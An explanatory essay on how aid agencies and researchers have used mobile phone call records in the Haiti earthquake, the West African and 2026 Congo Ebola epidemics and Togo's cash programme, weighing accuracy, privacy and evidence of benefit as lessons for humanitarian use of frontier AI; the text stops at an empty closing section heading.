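# Phone data in humanitarian crises and what it teaches about the emergency use of frontier AI

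## Phone records, aid agencies and frontier AI: the basics

Mobile phone companies keep a record of every call, text and data session that passes through their antennas. Since 2010, aid agencies and researchers have asked for these records after disasters and during epidemics, because they show roughly where people are and where they go. Critics have objected that the people concerned never agreed, that someone could identify them, that others could see the data and use it against them, and that the benefit was often unproven. Aid agencies now face a similar choice with frontier AI systems, products that run on the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The two technologies have little in common technically, but both are used in crises. Annan (2026) writes in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* that people living through a crisis are the least able to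 turn a technology down, dispute its mistakes or stop using it. Annan leads research at the International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large non-governmental organisation (NGO), and argues for using AI more.

### What a phone record contains

A call detail record (CDR) is the entry that a phone company stores for each call, text or data session. The company needs it to bill the customer and, according to Cinnamon, Jones and Adger's *Evidence and future potential of mobile phone data for disease disaster management*, also uses it to diagnose faults and plan the network. The format varies between operators, but *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* lists the typical fields as the encrypted numbers of both parties, the time and length of the call, and the identifier of the tower that carried it. A CDR is metadata, meaning that it describes a communication but does not include what was said or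 written.

Three invented records for one subscriber might look like this:

| Subscriber code | Date and time | Event | Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8f3a | 4 May, 07:12 | call | 7 |
| 8f3a | 4 May, 19:40 | text | 7 |
| 8f3a | 6 May, 12:05 | data session | 52 |

The operator also has a list of its towers' locations. If tower 7 is in a mining town and tower 52 is in a river port 90 kilometres away, the subscriber travelled from one to the other sometime between the evening of 4 May and noon on 6 May. The records don't show the route or the reason for the trip. They have no entry for 5 May because an unused phone generates no CDR. Flowminder, a Swedish non-profit that analyses phone data for governments and aid agencies, notes in its training material that such a file for a whole country often runs to billions of rows.

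A CDR gives the location of the tower, and the phone may be anywhere in the area that tower serves. Locations are therefore more precise where towers are closer together. Operators build many towers in cities, where each can handle only so many users, and few in the countryside, where one may serve a whole valley. *Leveraging Mobile Phone Data for Migration Flows* (2021) gives an area of about 100 by 100 metres in cities and a few kilometres in rural areas. For Afghanistan, *Mobile phone data reveal the effects of violence on internal displacement* gives about 500 metres in cities and 10 kilometres in rural areas. Afghanistan's sparser network presumably explains some of the difference. Where towers are far apart, a villager can walk to the next settlement without the records showing it, while someone who crosses a city appears at half a dozen towers. Many of the places where aid agencies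 most lack information are rural, where the records are least precise.

### From billing records to a mobility estimate

A mobility estimate is a figure for how many people moved between two areas, calculated from phone records. Producing one from a billing file takes several steps, and each involves a choice that changes the result.

The operator first replaces each phone number with a code, usually by hashing it. Hashing is a calculation that always turns the same number into the same code and is hard to reverse. The code has to stay the same from day to day so that analysts can follow a phone from one place to another. The resulting file still describes individuals, though without their names, so many researchers call it pseudonymised rather than anonymous. But usage is loose, and Flowminder's *Supporting surveillance and response priorities for the 2026 DRC Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak*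 (2026), an analysis for the current epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo, applies both words to the same records.

The analysts then assign each subscriber to a usual area. *Dynamic denominators*, a study of how seasonal travel distorts disease rates, assigned each person to the tower they used most between 8 pm and 6 am, since night-time records match census counts better than daytime ones. If a subscriber was silent for a night, the study filled in the known location closest in time, earlier or later. Flowminder was stricter in Congo. It counted a silent phone in its last known health zone (the district unit of the Congolese health system) for at most three days, then left it out until it reappeared.

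The next step is counting, which usually produces an origin–destination matrix. This is a table with a row for every area of departure and a column for every area of arrival, and each cell holds the number of subscribers who made that move. *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* (2023) uses one such table per day. Replacing individual records with counts for groups of people is called aggregation. Flowminder chose the counts in its *Understanding CDR aggregates* partly so that an operator with few resources could compute them quickly. An operator that does its own counting does not have to give anyone the individual records.

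For the 2026 epidemic, Flowminder used a different measure because it wanted to know where people from the infected zones spend their time. It identified every Vodacom subscriber who was active on at least two days between 4 and 17 May in any of four zones of Ituri province. It then followed these phones from 18 May to 8 June and calculated the average number of days they spent in each of the other zones. The average for the neighbouring zone of Lita was 1.09 days out of 22. The measure combines the number of visitors with their length of stay, so a zone that many people pass through briefly can score the same as one where a few people stay for a long time.

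The last step is to scale the count up to the whole population. Suppose that 700 subscribers of one operator move from a mining district to a port, and that the operator has 35% of the market. (The figure is close to the real share of Vodacom, Congo's largest operator, which Reuters' *Health officials turn to mobile-phone data to track Ebola spread in Congo* (2026) puts at nearly 35%.) Then:

estimated movers = observed movers ÷ market share = 700 ÷ 0.35 = 2,000

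This holds only if the subscribers resemble everyone else. Say the district has 20,000 inhabitants with one phone each. The operator has 7,000 customers there, of whom 700, or 10%, moved. The estimate of 2,000 is right if 10% of the other 13,000 moved too. If only 5% of them did, the true total is 700 + 650 = 1,350, and the estimate is almost 50% too high.

An operator's market share is its share of subscriptions, not of people. If half the inhabitants have no phone, the operator's customers are only 17.5% of the population, and the estimate from the same 700 movers rises to 4,000. This assumes that people without phones travel as much as people with them, which seems doubtful. People who carry two SIM cards cause an error in the opposite direction, and a family that shares a phone counts as one traveller. Heavy phone users also appear to move more because they leave more records. Flowminder's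 *Indicators and metrics* (2026), the method document for its estimates in Haiti, treats this effect separately from whether subscribers represent the population.

Flowminder uses surveys to correct its monthly reports on Congo for phone ownership and market share. It did not do this for its June 2026 Ebola analysis, so those figures cover only Vodacom's subscribers. The analysis also had no usable data for 66 of the country's 519 health zones. The missing correction matters less here than it would in a headcount, because the analysis was meant to rank destinations, and multiplying every figure by the same factor does not change their order. This assumes that other operators' customers travel to the same places.

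### Who holds the records, who asks and who can say yes

The phone operator holds the records, so in practice no one else can use them without its cooperation. The telecommunications regulator supervises the operators and can make a release easier or harder. Health ministries can request records with the authority of the state, which UN bodies, NGOs and universities lack. What each may legally demand or permit varies by country, but the Covid-19 response in Congo shows how they can work together.

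This account comes from *Turning mobile big data insights into public health responses* (Gueguen, Snel and Mutonji, 2022), whose writers took part in the project. Gueguen and Snel worked for the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, and Mutonji for ANICiiS, the health ministry's digital agency. In May 2020 the GSMA brought ANICiiS together with the operator Orange. They were then joined by Flowminder and two more operators, Vodacom and Africell, all of which were already helping the presidential Covid-19 task force. Part of Flowminder's money came from a programme of the International Organization for Migration, a UN body. ANICiiS sent the GSMA a formal letter of intent in June. Orange, Vodacom and Africell all agreed to provide aggregated data free of charge. The regulator endorsed the project, which Gueguen and colleagues say did much to win the operators' trust. Subscribers were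 not party to any of these agreements.

The three operators handled their data differently. Orange had its own analytics subsidiary process the records and passed only totals to a Kinshasa software firm, which built a dashboard for the authorities. Vodacom and Africell worked directly with Flowminder. Nobody merged the three companies' data, partly for technical reasons and partly because many people own several SIM cards.

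Where the calculation takes place matters for privacy. Flowminder states that under the 2026 arrangement no individual-level data leaves Vodacom's premises, but it also thanks the company in the acknowledgements for providing pseudonymised call detail records. Both statements can be true if Flowminder's analysts worked with the records inside Vodacom's systems, as the privacy note implies.

Academic researchers usually deal with an operator more directly. *Mobile phone data reveal the effects of violence on internal displacement* is based on four years of records, roughly 20 billion events, obtained from one of Afghanistan's largest networks.

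"Aid agency" is a broad term that covers UN bodies such as the World Food Programme (WFP) and the refugee agency UNHCR, the Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations, NGOs such as the IRC, and local volunteer networks such as Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms. Few of the smaller ones could negotiate with a phone company or employ people to analyse billions of records, but almost any of them can open an account with an AI company. That is probably the largest practical difference between phone data and frontier AI.

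### Frontier AI systems and what aid workers do with them

A general-purpose AI model can answer questions, translate, summarise documents and write software without separate training for each task. A frontier AI system is a product built on one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a system that counts as frontier one year may not the next. Much of the AI used in aid work is not frontier AI. For instance, the tools that UNHCR is trying out to manage pharmacy stocks in Tanzania make only one kind of prediction.

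The same model can be used in different products. A chatbot answers a person's questions, such as where a refugee can renew a permit. An analysis tool examines a body of material for a specialist. UNHCR is piloting one that helps its teams compare laws and policies on displaced people across more than 200 countries. An AI agent can also act through software tools, for example by updating a distribution list, messaging the families on it and ordering the supplies. An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has read it, unlike a chatbot's, which does harm only if someone believes it.

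Aid workers do not always use the word "agent" so strictly. The International Rescue Committee says it designs its agents much as one would write a job description, specifying each one's role, safety protocols and limits on what it should know. Some of these agents may be chatbots in the sense used here.

Aid workers have taken up AI quickly. In 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, only a handful of aid organisations were exploring AI, and it was hard to find enough people to interview on the subject, according to a paper from the Humanitarian Practice Network. The best recent figures come from a January 2026 survey with 1,729 responses, which the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, a training body, ran with the NGO Data Friendly Space. Parkinson (2026), in *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?*, reports that 75% of respondents use AI daily or weekly and 30% use custom-built AI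 agents, which the 2025 questionnaire did not cover. Only 9% work in organisations that have integrated AI widely, and only 23% in organisations with a formal AI policy, up one percentage point from the year before.

People who answer a survey about AI are probably keener on it than their colleagues, so the 75% may be too high for the sector. That bias is less likely to explain the gap between use and policy. The gap is widest in local organisations, which have the most daily users. Only 13% of these organisations have an AI policy, compared with 39% of UN agencies. When 28 Sudanese responders, some from the Emergency Response Rooms, took an AI course in Arabic in November 2025, they were already using AI tools without guidance.

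*How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* lists 20 AI projects at the International Rescue Committee (IRC). The best documented belongs to Signpost, the IRC's information service for displaced people, which operates in nearly 30 countries and more than 25 languages. Before any client saw the output of Signpost's AI assistant, staff tested it for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya, scoring its answers for safety, attention to the client and sensitivity to trauma. The pass rate rose from 52% to 77%. Because nearly one answer in four still failed, the IRC says, it kept a person between the assistant and the client for every response and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model. Staff reported working about 70% faster. A second project, aprendIA, coaches teachers over WhatsApp, and the IRC expects it to reach nearly a million children in Nigeria by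 the end of 2026 at about $0.20 per child. All these figures come from the IRC, and those for aprendIA measure reach and cost, not what the children learned.

The UN trials are at an earlier stage. WFP is preparing an amphibious truck that a driver can steer remotely on the most dangerous stretch of a journey, with field tests due in Uganda in 2028, according to Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026). Its engineers use AI to process the sensor data but insist on a human at the controls. Another UN initiative, Disha, has Google and the consultancy McKinsey among its partners. One Disha project uses AI to assess building damage in satellite images, and another uses it to detect mass movements of people in anonymised phone data, so AI and phone data are already being used together.

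### Four episodes

Much of the argument over phone records in emergencies goes back to a few cases.

- 2010, Haiti: after the January earthquake, and again when cholera broke out in October, researchers used an operator's records to estimate where people had gone.
- 2014–16, West Africa: during the Ebola epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, researchers and journalists called for the release of phone records, and critics disputed both the legality and the usefulness of the idea. Of the 48 publications that Cinnamon and colleagues reviewed on phone data in disasters and disease, 25 dealt mainly with this epidemic.
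- 2020–21, Covid-19: governments in many countries used aggregated phone data to see whether restrictions had reduced travel, in Congo through the arrangement described above.
- 2026, Democratic Republic of Congo: the authorities declared an outbreak of the Bundibugyo species of Ebola, for which there is no approved vaccine, on 15 May. By early September it had infected more than 6,250 people and killed 3,039. Reuters described the use of phone data as a first for an Ebola response, although Vodacom and Flowminder had been partners since the country's 2018 outbreak. In November, Gavi's *Could mobile phone data help predict where Ebola will spread next?* reported a study in *Science* in which movements from March, before anyone had recognised the outbreak, strongly predicted which health zones would later report infections.

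## The dispute over phone records in the West African Ebola epidemic

The West African epidemic began in December 2013 in Guéckédou, a Guinean district near the borders with Liberia and Sierra Leone. By July 2016, when the three countries had contained it, 28,616 people had caught the disease and 11,310 had died. Flowminder asked the region's phone operators for their records soon after the first signs of the outbreak, and by the autumn of 2014 its request had become a public campaign. The main critics published in 2016 and 2018, after the emergency.

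### The case for release

At the end of September, *Containing the Ebola Outbreak* (Wesolowski, Buckee and colleagues, 2014) made the scientific case for using phone records. Wesolowski and Buckee were epidemiologists at Harvard, and several co-authors, including Linus Bengtsson, belonged to Flowminder. They argued that health officials who know how many people go from one place to another can estimate where the disease will appear next and prepare for it, because an infected traveller can start a new outbreak on arrival. Travel had already carried the virus through Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia and on to Nigeria and Senegal. Phone operators had current figures on people's movements, which are a better guide than older ones because people travel differently when they hear of an epidemic or when the government restricts travel.

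Wesolowski and colleagues argued that operators need not open their databases, because aggregated figures on movement between populations, which an operator could produce itself, "will often be sufficient". They also noted that phone records could not track people across a border and that phone ownership was uneven, although a study in Kenya suggested that this unevenness had little effect on estimates of the main routes.

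Since they had no records from the countries at the centre of the epidemic, the group built a substitute from data on Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal and Kenya. It was a set of models that predict travel from the size of two places and the distance between them. The best-known model of this type is the gravity model, which *Key data for outbreak evaluation*, a review of the data that epidemiologists need in an outbreak, credits with useful predictions for the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya. In its simplest form:

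trips between A and B = k × (population of A × population of B) ÷ distance²

Here k is a constant that analysts fit to real data, and they usually fit the exponents too. Suppose a town of 50,000 people is 100 kilometres from a city of 200,000 and 20 kilometres from a smaller town of 20,000. The formula gives 1,000,000 × k for the city and 2,500,000 × k for the smaller town, so the model predicts two and a half times as much traffic to the smaller town. If the army then closes the road to it, the prediction stays the same, because neither the populations nor the distance has changed. Live phone records would reflect the closure, which is the best argument for releasing them. Their counterfactual benefit is how much better things would have gone with them than with the best available alternative, the models that officials could already download for free.

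The Economist's *Waiting on hold* (2014) brought the case to a general audience a month later. One of the earlier studies it relied on used phone records from Mexico's 2009 swine flu epidemic. It found that medical alerts had not made people travel less, but government closures of shops and offices had, and that this reduced infections. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* estimates that the peak was about 10% lower and came some 40 hours later as a result. All these studies used old records, but The Economist saw no reason why analysts could not work on records as they came in.

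In *Enabling Humanitarian Use of Mobile Phone Data* (2014), a paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, de Montjoye, Kendall and Kerry asked why so few phone records were shared. They found that companies had no accepted practice for sharing records while protecting privacy, and that the law was uncertain and varied by country. Kerry's summary, *How to Use Big Data to Combat Ebola*, recommends agreed best practices, trusted third parties to manage and audit the data, and simpler laws that allow for health emergencies. These proposals would take years to carry out, but the Brookings paper also refers to "immediate use in the fight against Ebola".

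### The malaria study behind the proposal

Much of the confidence came from a study of malaria in Kenya, published in *Science* in 2012, that Wesolowski and Buckee had both worked on. The researchers used the phone records of 14,816,521 subscribers from 2008 and 2009 to work out where each subscriber spent most of their time and where they travelled. They combined these movements with estimates of how common malaria was in each area.

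Combining travel data with infection rates can show where malaria control would help most. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people travel to Nairobi from a lakeside district where 20% carry the malaria parasite, and 5,000 travel from a highland district where 1% do. The first group brings about 200 infections and the second about 50. A control programme would do best to concentrate on the lakeside district, although far fewer people come from there. The real study found that travellers had brought in many of Nairobi's malaria cases, and it identified the places most likely to spread the disease.

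Related work by the same group also measured how far people roam, using the radius of gyration. This is the square root of the average squared distance between a person's recorded locations and their average location. If a woman has three records at home and one 40 kilometres away, her average location is 10 kilometres from home, and her records are 10, 10, 10 and 30 kilometres from that point. The average of the squared distances is 300, so the radius is about 17 kilometres. It would be the same whether she had gone to a market or a funeral, a difference that hardly matters for malaria but matters a great deal for Ebola.

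### The critics' argument

Erikson (2018), in *Cell Phones ≠ Self and Other Problems with Big Data Detection*, gives the most detailed case against the proposal. Erikson, an anthropologist, worked in Sierra Leone with three graduate students in 2013 and 2014. They lived in Freetown, the capital, for at least three months each and recorded more than 70 interviews for a project on how aid organisations use data. The argument runs roughly as follows:

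1. Stopping Ebola means finding particular people: the sick, and those who have touched them or their bodies.
2. The method on offer came from malaria, where it is enough to know about places and averages.
3. In Sierra Leone a phone does not stand for one person.
4. Many people in the area where the epidemic began had no network coverage.
5. The records therefore could not have found the people who mattered, and the effort to get them drew attention from work that could.

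Erikson's contrast between the two diseases is well supported. Mosquitoes carry malaria, so a health ministry can fight it in a given place without knowing who is infected. Buckee told a conference in 2012 that, for the malaria model, "You don't have to worry too much about face-to-face contact." Ebola spread mainly when people nursed sick relatives or prepared the dead for burial. Malaria is also always present in much of Kenya, so records and prevalence estimates several years old could still be informative, whereas an epidemic changes from week to week.

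Erikson counts it as a mistake to assume that mobility drove transmission, but transmission and geographical spread are separate things, so travel could still have been important. A man may catch Ebola by washing his uncle's body and then take a bus to Freetown. Burial teams need to know how people become infected, and whoever decides where to open a treatment centre needs to know where infected people travel. Later evidence from Congo supports the advocates on this point, including the analysis reported in CIDRAP's *Human travel drove Ebola spread in DR Congo, outbreak reconstruction suggests* and the *Science* study that Gavi described.

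Erikson's interviews showed that families shared phones, and that in rural areas a whole neighbourhood or village might share one. Abdul, a 17-year-old in Freetown, had owned six phones in five years. He had given one to a friend, and people he could name had "stolen" two others. Fatmata, an HIV counsellor, had four phones, one for each main network, because calls between networks were expensive and electricity was too irregular to keep one phone charged. Erikson bought a SIM card through the window of an airport shuttle bus, and the seller did not ask for a name or address.

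These habits damage some uses of the records more than others. An operator that does not know its customers' names cannot give a contact tracer a list of people to visit. But Fatmata, with her four phones, would appear as one traveller in any single operator's records, provided she carried that operator's phone, and as four only if someone merged the operators' files. Sharing is a bigger problem, because if a village's only phone stays behind when someone travels, the records miss the trip. Nobody had measured how much these habits biased travel estimates in Sierra Leone. The advocates' evidence that such biases were small came from Kenya, and Erikson's evidence that they were large came from interviews, mostly with townspeople, that were not designed to measure the effect on travel estimates.

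The phone ownership figures deserve more scrutiny than they received. The Brookings paper reported 89 active subscriptions per 100 inhabitants of the developing world, and Kerry's summary described these as 89 mobile phones. Erikson points out that such rates count people like Fatmata several times and so hide the many rural people with no phone, including those in the area where Ebola emerged. A coverage map from October 2014 showed large gaps around that border region.

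Erikson largely credits contact tracing, in which hundreds of Sierra Leoneans went from house to house, with ending the epidemic in Sierra Leone. But another critic, Brugh (2016), summarising a discussion among aid technologists in *Big data, ebola data, + responsible data*, calls the value of contact tracing for Ebola uncertain in general.

In *Ebola: A Big Data Disaster*, McDonald (2016), then at the messaging organisation FrontlineSMS, criticised the standard of proof applied to the use of phone data. McDonald argued that the chaos of a disaster gives outsiders an implied licence to experiment, on the assumption that new methods can only help, and that advocates concentrated on getting the data and described its benefits optimistically without examining the risks as rigorously. This criticism fits the 2014 commentary by Wesolowski and colleagues fairly well. They called the benefits "clear"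 and the value of the data "undeniable", but the earlier work they cited consisted of promising analyses. They gave no example of an epidemic that had gone better because officials had used phone records.

In 2014 the press celebrated HealthMap, an American website that scans online news for signs of disease, for spotting Ebola nine days before the World Health Organization (WHO) announced the outbreak on 23 March. Erikson notes that HealthMap's software searched in English and missed early notices in French, and that Guinea's government had reported the outbreak to the WHO before HealthMap found its first item. Erikson had already read about a strange haemorrhagic fever on 27 February.

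### Tracing individuals and estimating flows

The advocates reply that the critics were arguing against a different proposal. In theirs, a health ministry would use movement estimates to decide where to send its teams, and contact tracers would still have to find people in person.

Suppose a woman in a village in Kailahun, the Sierra Leonean district nearest to Guéckédou, falls ill after nursing her brother. A contact tracer asks her, or her relatives if she has died, for the names of everyone who touched her, and checks on those people every day for 21 days. Her phone records would be nearly useless for this. They would show whom she had called, but people mostly call those who are somewhere else. They would also show which tower her phone had used, but perhaps several thousand other subscribers used the same one.

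Suppose instead that an operator counts 400 subscribers a week travelling from Kailahun to the city of Kenema, 150 to Bo and 90 to Freetown (the numbers are invented). A ministry with two spare teams might send them to Kenema and Bo, and would not need anyone's name to do so. As with Flowminder's ranking of destinations in Congo, an error matters only if it differs between routes, for example if people from villages without coverage mostly went to Bo. The decision would also change if the sick travelled differently from the healthy, say to a hospital or to relatives who could nurse them, which a count of all travellers cannot show.

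The 2014 commentary supports the reply. It proposes using flows between populations to help decide where to intervene, and it does not propose tracing anyone. Erikson's account is less reliable here because it describes a plan to map the population as a plan to track the sick. Erikson writes that the researchers wanted maps of "where Ebola-infected people were", then quotes The Economist on where they were travelling. The original sentence in The Economist refers to maps of where people are and does not mention infection.

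Yet people other than the critics had raised the idea of tracking individuals. Kerry's summary says that the Brookings group had considered limited circumstances in which phone data might be used to select specific people to identify and contact, although this was in a separate scenario from the one on disease. A military officer at a conference described to Erikson how a sick person's phone might lead a drone to them. Brugh writes that people who had suggested using call records for contact tracing had indicated that it probably wouldn't work for Ebola. Their doubt counts against contact tracing, the more intrusive proposal, but not against the milder one.

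The two sides are closer on the milder proposal than their tone suggests. Erikson allows that, even if the model had worked, it could have identified only "vague geographies for additional interventions", which is roughly what Wesolowski and colleagues offered. They disagree about how useful such a map is in the middle of an epidemic. In principle, a simple test would have been to draw one map from live phone records and another from the gravity model, then see which better predicted the next districts to report cases. Without the records, nobody could run this test in 2014. Erikson's statement that phone data "did not work" is too strong, since nobody had tried it.

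### What the operators released

Published accounts contradict each other on whether the records left the operators. McDonald says that nearly every affected country except Liberia released them. Erikson says that the talks in Sierra Leone broke down and the researchers got nothing. In 2026, Reuters presented the use of phone data in Ebola outbreaks as new. Dating each release resolves most of the conflict.

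| Country | When | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | by September 2014 | Orange made records available, which researchers used to model travel elsewhere in the region | Wesolowski and colleagues |
| Sierra Leone | second half of 2014 | Talks broke down and the researchers received no records | Erikson |
| Liberia | by October 2014 | The health ministry and phone companies began a pilot to analyse aggregated data on calls to the Ebola helpline | The Economist |
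| Liberia, Sierra Leone, Guinea | 2015 | Operators' records went into a UN demonstration project | ITU's *Big Data for development* |

In the worst months of the epidemic, the researchers had no call detail records from the three countries at its centre. The Economist reported that the GSMA led the negotiations so that researchers would make a single request, and that several UN agencies joined in the summer. The negotiations failed after long discussions in September. The GSMA, which serves the operators, could not compel them to release the records, and the regulators, who could have, did not. Privacy and commercial secrecy played a part, but The Economist put most of the blame on the lack of precedent.

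McDonald's claim doesn't fit this period, unless it rests on Senegal, which had an imported case. It fits 2015 better, but by then Liberia was no exception. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, ran the demonstration project in 2015. *Call detail record (CDR) analysis* (Shibasaki, 2017) used Liberian records for June and July of that year from three operators, Lonestar, Cellcom and Novafone. *Anonymity Preserving IoT-Based COVID-19 and Other Infectious Disease Contact Tracing Model* (Garg, Chukwu and colleagues, 2020) reports 1.8 billion records from Sierra Leone for the same two months, from Africell, Airtel and Smart. Liberia's refusal in 2014 was a matter of law and consent, and it evidently did not bind the country's operators a year later.

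The ITU project used more sensitive data than the 2014 commentary had asked for. The operators supplied individual records, with codes in place of phone numbers and handset identities, and the analysts followed phones for 48 hours after they had passed through a hazard area. They also traced handsets from one country's network to another's, which Wesolowski and colleagues had thought impossible with such records. This tracing required each handset to have the same code in all three countries' files, so it could not have been done from each operator's own table of totals. The analysis found more movement between neighbouring villages on either side of a border than to and from the central areas of the neighbouring country. This would have been useful to know in 2014, but the pattern might have been different then, because the records come from the containment stage of the epidemic.

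The Liberian records also support the advocates on coverage, because the number of phone users in each district closely tracked its population. But on an average day the records included only about 765,000 users in a country of 4.3 million, or at most 18% of the population. The match is therefore weaker evidence that the records show where people go than that they show where people live.

Accounts differ on whether the project helped to fight Ebola. Garg and colleagues write that the authorities used the information to manage containment. The ITU says, more cautiously, that the project showed the potential of such data for this epidemic and future ones. Shibasaki's slides, dated 26 August 2015, map Sierra Leone's population for 7 June and list real-time monitoring as future work. The authorities could hardly have directed teams with an analysis that ran more than two months behind, so the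 ITU's version is more believable.

This also explains the 2026 reports of a "first" for phone data in an Ebola epidemic. Lecourrier.vn's *RDCongo : utilisation des données mobiles pour prévoir la propagation d'Ebola* (2026) attributes the claim to the WHO and Flowminder, which was among those asking for the records in 2014. Ncube (2026), in *Congo Is Using Phone Movement Data to Get Ahead of Ebola*, makes the narrower claim that such data is guiding Congo's response for the first time. The claim of a first is reasonable if it refers to using phone data during an Ebola response, but call records from an Ebola epidemic had been analysed before.

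### Opportunity cost

A tool that does no harm can still be a bad choice if the people who worked on it would otherwise have done something more useful. Erikson believes that this happened in 2014. For four months at the height of the epidemic, the computational epidemiologists and some employees of UNICEF and UN Global Pulse (the UN's big data initiative) tried to obtain the records. They sought help from Sierra Leone's National Ebola Response Committee, other parts of the country's government and the UN's Ebola mission, all of which were trying to contain the epidemic. Erikson adds that phone companies could have put their effort into extra networks and satellite links for medical teams in the worst-hit areas.

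The argument is plausible, but Erikson does not estimate how many hours the request took from scarce people already on the spot, such as committee members, regulators and the operators' engineers, or name any task that went undone because of it. The time spent by academics in Boston was little loss to Sierra Leone, since they would not have become contact tracers in Kailahun if they had dropped the idea.

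Other data efforts in the epidemic ran into similar problems. *Introduction of Mobile Health Tools to Support Ebola Surveillance and Contact Tracing* (Sacks, Zehe and colleagues, 2015) describes an app for contact tracers in Guinea. Although the app supported the task that Erikson considers decisive, it was hampered by software limits, users with little technical experience, poor coordination between partners and a government with limited capacity to use the data. Brugh reports that most organisations in the response would say that data sharing rarely improved coordination. The exceptions, including the Humanitarian Data Exchange, had paid attention to which data responders could use.

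The advocates could probably have made a request that was much easier to grant. By The Economist's account, the negotiations were about giving selected researchers access to the operators' records, which would have required regulators' orders and legal agreements in each country. The researchers wrote in their commentary that tables of totals would often be enough and that operators could produce them fairly easily. The Liberian helpline pilot came close to that arrangement, since local staff analysed aggregated data with outside advice. The Economist complained that the data was not going to the people best qualified to interpret it.

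## Evidence of benefit: Haiti, Togo and the 2026 Ebola epidemic

In 2014, advocates of using phone records could not name an epidemic that had gone better because officials had used the records. The evidence on whether they could now comes from studies of the 2010 disasters in Haiti, a cash programme in Togo, and the 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo. These sources are hard to compare because "phone data helped" can mean several different things.

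### Four levels of evidence

A claim of benefit can rest on any of four findings, and each is usually harder to establish than the one before it.

1. **Accuracy:** the estimate agrees with an independent measurement.
2. **Timing:** the estimate reached someone with the power to act while the decision was still open.
3. **Influence:** that person did something different because of it.
4. **Counterfactual benefit:** the change helped people more than the best available alternative would have.

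Suppose a health ministry has ten teams and uses phone records to decide where to send them. Eight arrive before the first case. Using a road map and some local knowledge instead, the ministry would have got six teams to the right places in time. If each early team prevents 15 infections, the ministry may report that using phone records prevented 8 × 15 = 120 infections. The counterfactual benefit is (8 − 6) × 15 = 30 infections prevented. If the teams arrive without gloves or tests, the benefit is zero, however good the estimate was.

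Analysts can check a tool's accuracy with data they already have. To show that it influenced decisions, they need a record of officials' reasons, and to show that it improved outcomes, they need a comparison with places or people that did not have it. Few agencies collect either during an emergency, so most published evidence concerns accuracy.

### Haiti: accurate estimates, unknown influence

Bengtsson, Lu and colleagues (2011) used records from the operator Digicel to estimate how many people had left Port-au-Prince, Haiti's capital, after the January 2010 earthquake, in *Improved response to disasters and outbreaks by tracking population movements*. They kept only the 1.9 million SIM cards that had made a call both before the earthquake and in the last month of the study, so that phones lost in the rubble would not be counted as people. Port-au-Prince had 3.2 inhabitants for each of these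 cards. Of the cards in the city on the day of the earthquake, 197,484 had left 19 days later. Multiplying by 3.2 gives about 630,000 people.

A large UN household survey later asked Haitians where they had gone. The phone estimates of how displaced people were distributed across the country matched the survey well, and more closely than the figures Haiti's civil protection agency had issued during the emergency did. This is good evidence for the estimated destinations but weaker evidence for the total of 630,000, which depends on the multiplier of 3.2 and on the assumption that people without a Digicel phone left at the same rate as those with one.

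These estimates could not have guided the relief effort in January, because the researchers needed records from the following months to decide which SIM cards to include. They worked faster when cholera broke out in October, following 138,560 SIM cards from the outbreak area and producing reports within 12 hours of receiving the data. The Haiti work did well on accuracy and, for cholera, reasonably well on timing, but the study was not designed to show what relief agencies did differently as a result.

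The cholera records also allowed a comparison that nobody could run in West Africa in 2014. In *Using Mobile Phone Data to Predict the Spatial Spread of Cholera*, Bengtsson, Gaudart and colleagues (2015) tested whether travel estimated from 2.9 million SIM cards predicted which of 78 areas would have an outbreak within seven days. They compared the phone model with two gravity models, which estimate travel from population and distance. Each model's score is the probability that it gives a higher risk to an area that goes on to have an outbreak than to one that does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The phone model scored 0.79 and the gravity models 0.74 and 0.66, even though the researchers had tuned the gravity models on the complete epidemic, which is impossible in real time. Phone records therefore probably improved predictions in Haiti, but the better gravity model came fairly close.

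### Togo: the records decided who was paid

Togo's government launched a cash programme called Novissi in April 2020 to help people who had lost income in the pandemic. It had no up-to-date register of poor households. When it extended the programme to the countryside with the NGO GiveDirectly, it chose the 100 poorest cantons (local districts) and then used phone metadata to choose the poorest subscribers within them. Researchers had surveyed several thousand subscribers by phone about their living standards, trained a machine-learning model to recognise the calling patterns of poor people, and used it to score the other subscribers.

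Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, compared this method with the alternatives, mainly on exclusion errors, the share of people poor enough to qualify whom a method would miss. The phone method made 4–21% fewer of these errors than the geographic options the government had considered, but 9–35% more than methods that would have needed a full register of households, which Togo did not have. These percentages are relative, so if choosing by district missed 60 of every 100 poor people, the phone method would miss between 47 and 58.

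Many of those wrongly excluded were never assessed by the model. Applicants needed a SIM card and a voter card, and had to hear about the programme and register through a phone menu. The model then rejected some poor people whose phone use resembled that of richer people. Aiken and colleagues did not find that it excluded women or particular ethnic groups more than the alternatives did. Their comparison leaves out people without phones, who are generally among the poorest.

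Novissi clearly meets the criteria of timing and influence, since the model's scores determined who received money during the emergency. The evidence of counterfactual benefit is also better than in Haiti, because the researchers estimated how many more poor people the phone method reached than the realistic alternative would have. A separate randomised trial of Novissi found that the money improved recipients' food security and mental health. The government could also have handed out the cash by district, so the benefit of the phone data is only the improvement in who got it.

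*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues) found that phone records alone did not reveal the improvement in the same trial, although the survey did. A model that can tell poor people from richer ones may still fail to detect changes in a person's situation. Poverty models also go out of date. *Moving Targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) used surveys from six countries to study the standard method of predicting poverty from a short list of household characteristics. The method's accuracy fell by between one and two percentage points a year, partly because the link between the characteristics and poverty changed and partly because the household data grew old. Phone models may well lose accuracy faster, since a new tariff or a cheaper handset can change how people call without making them richer.

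### Congo: what the lists predicted

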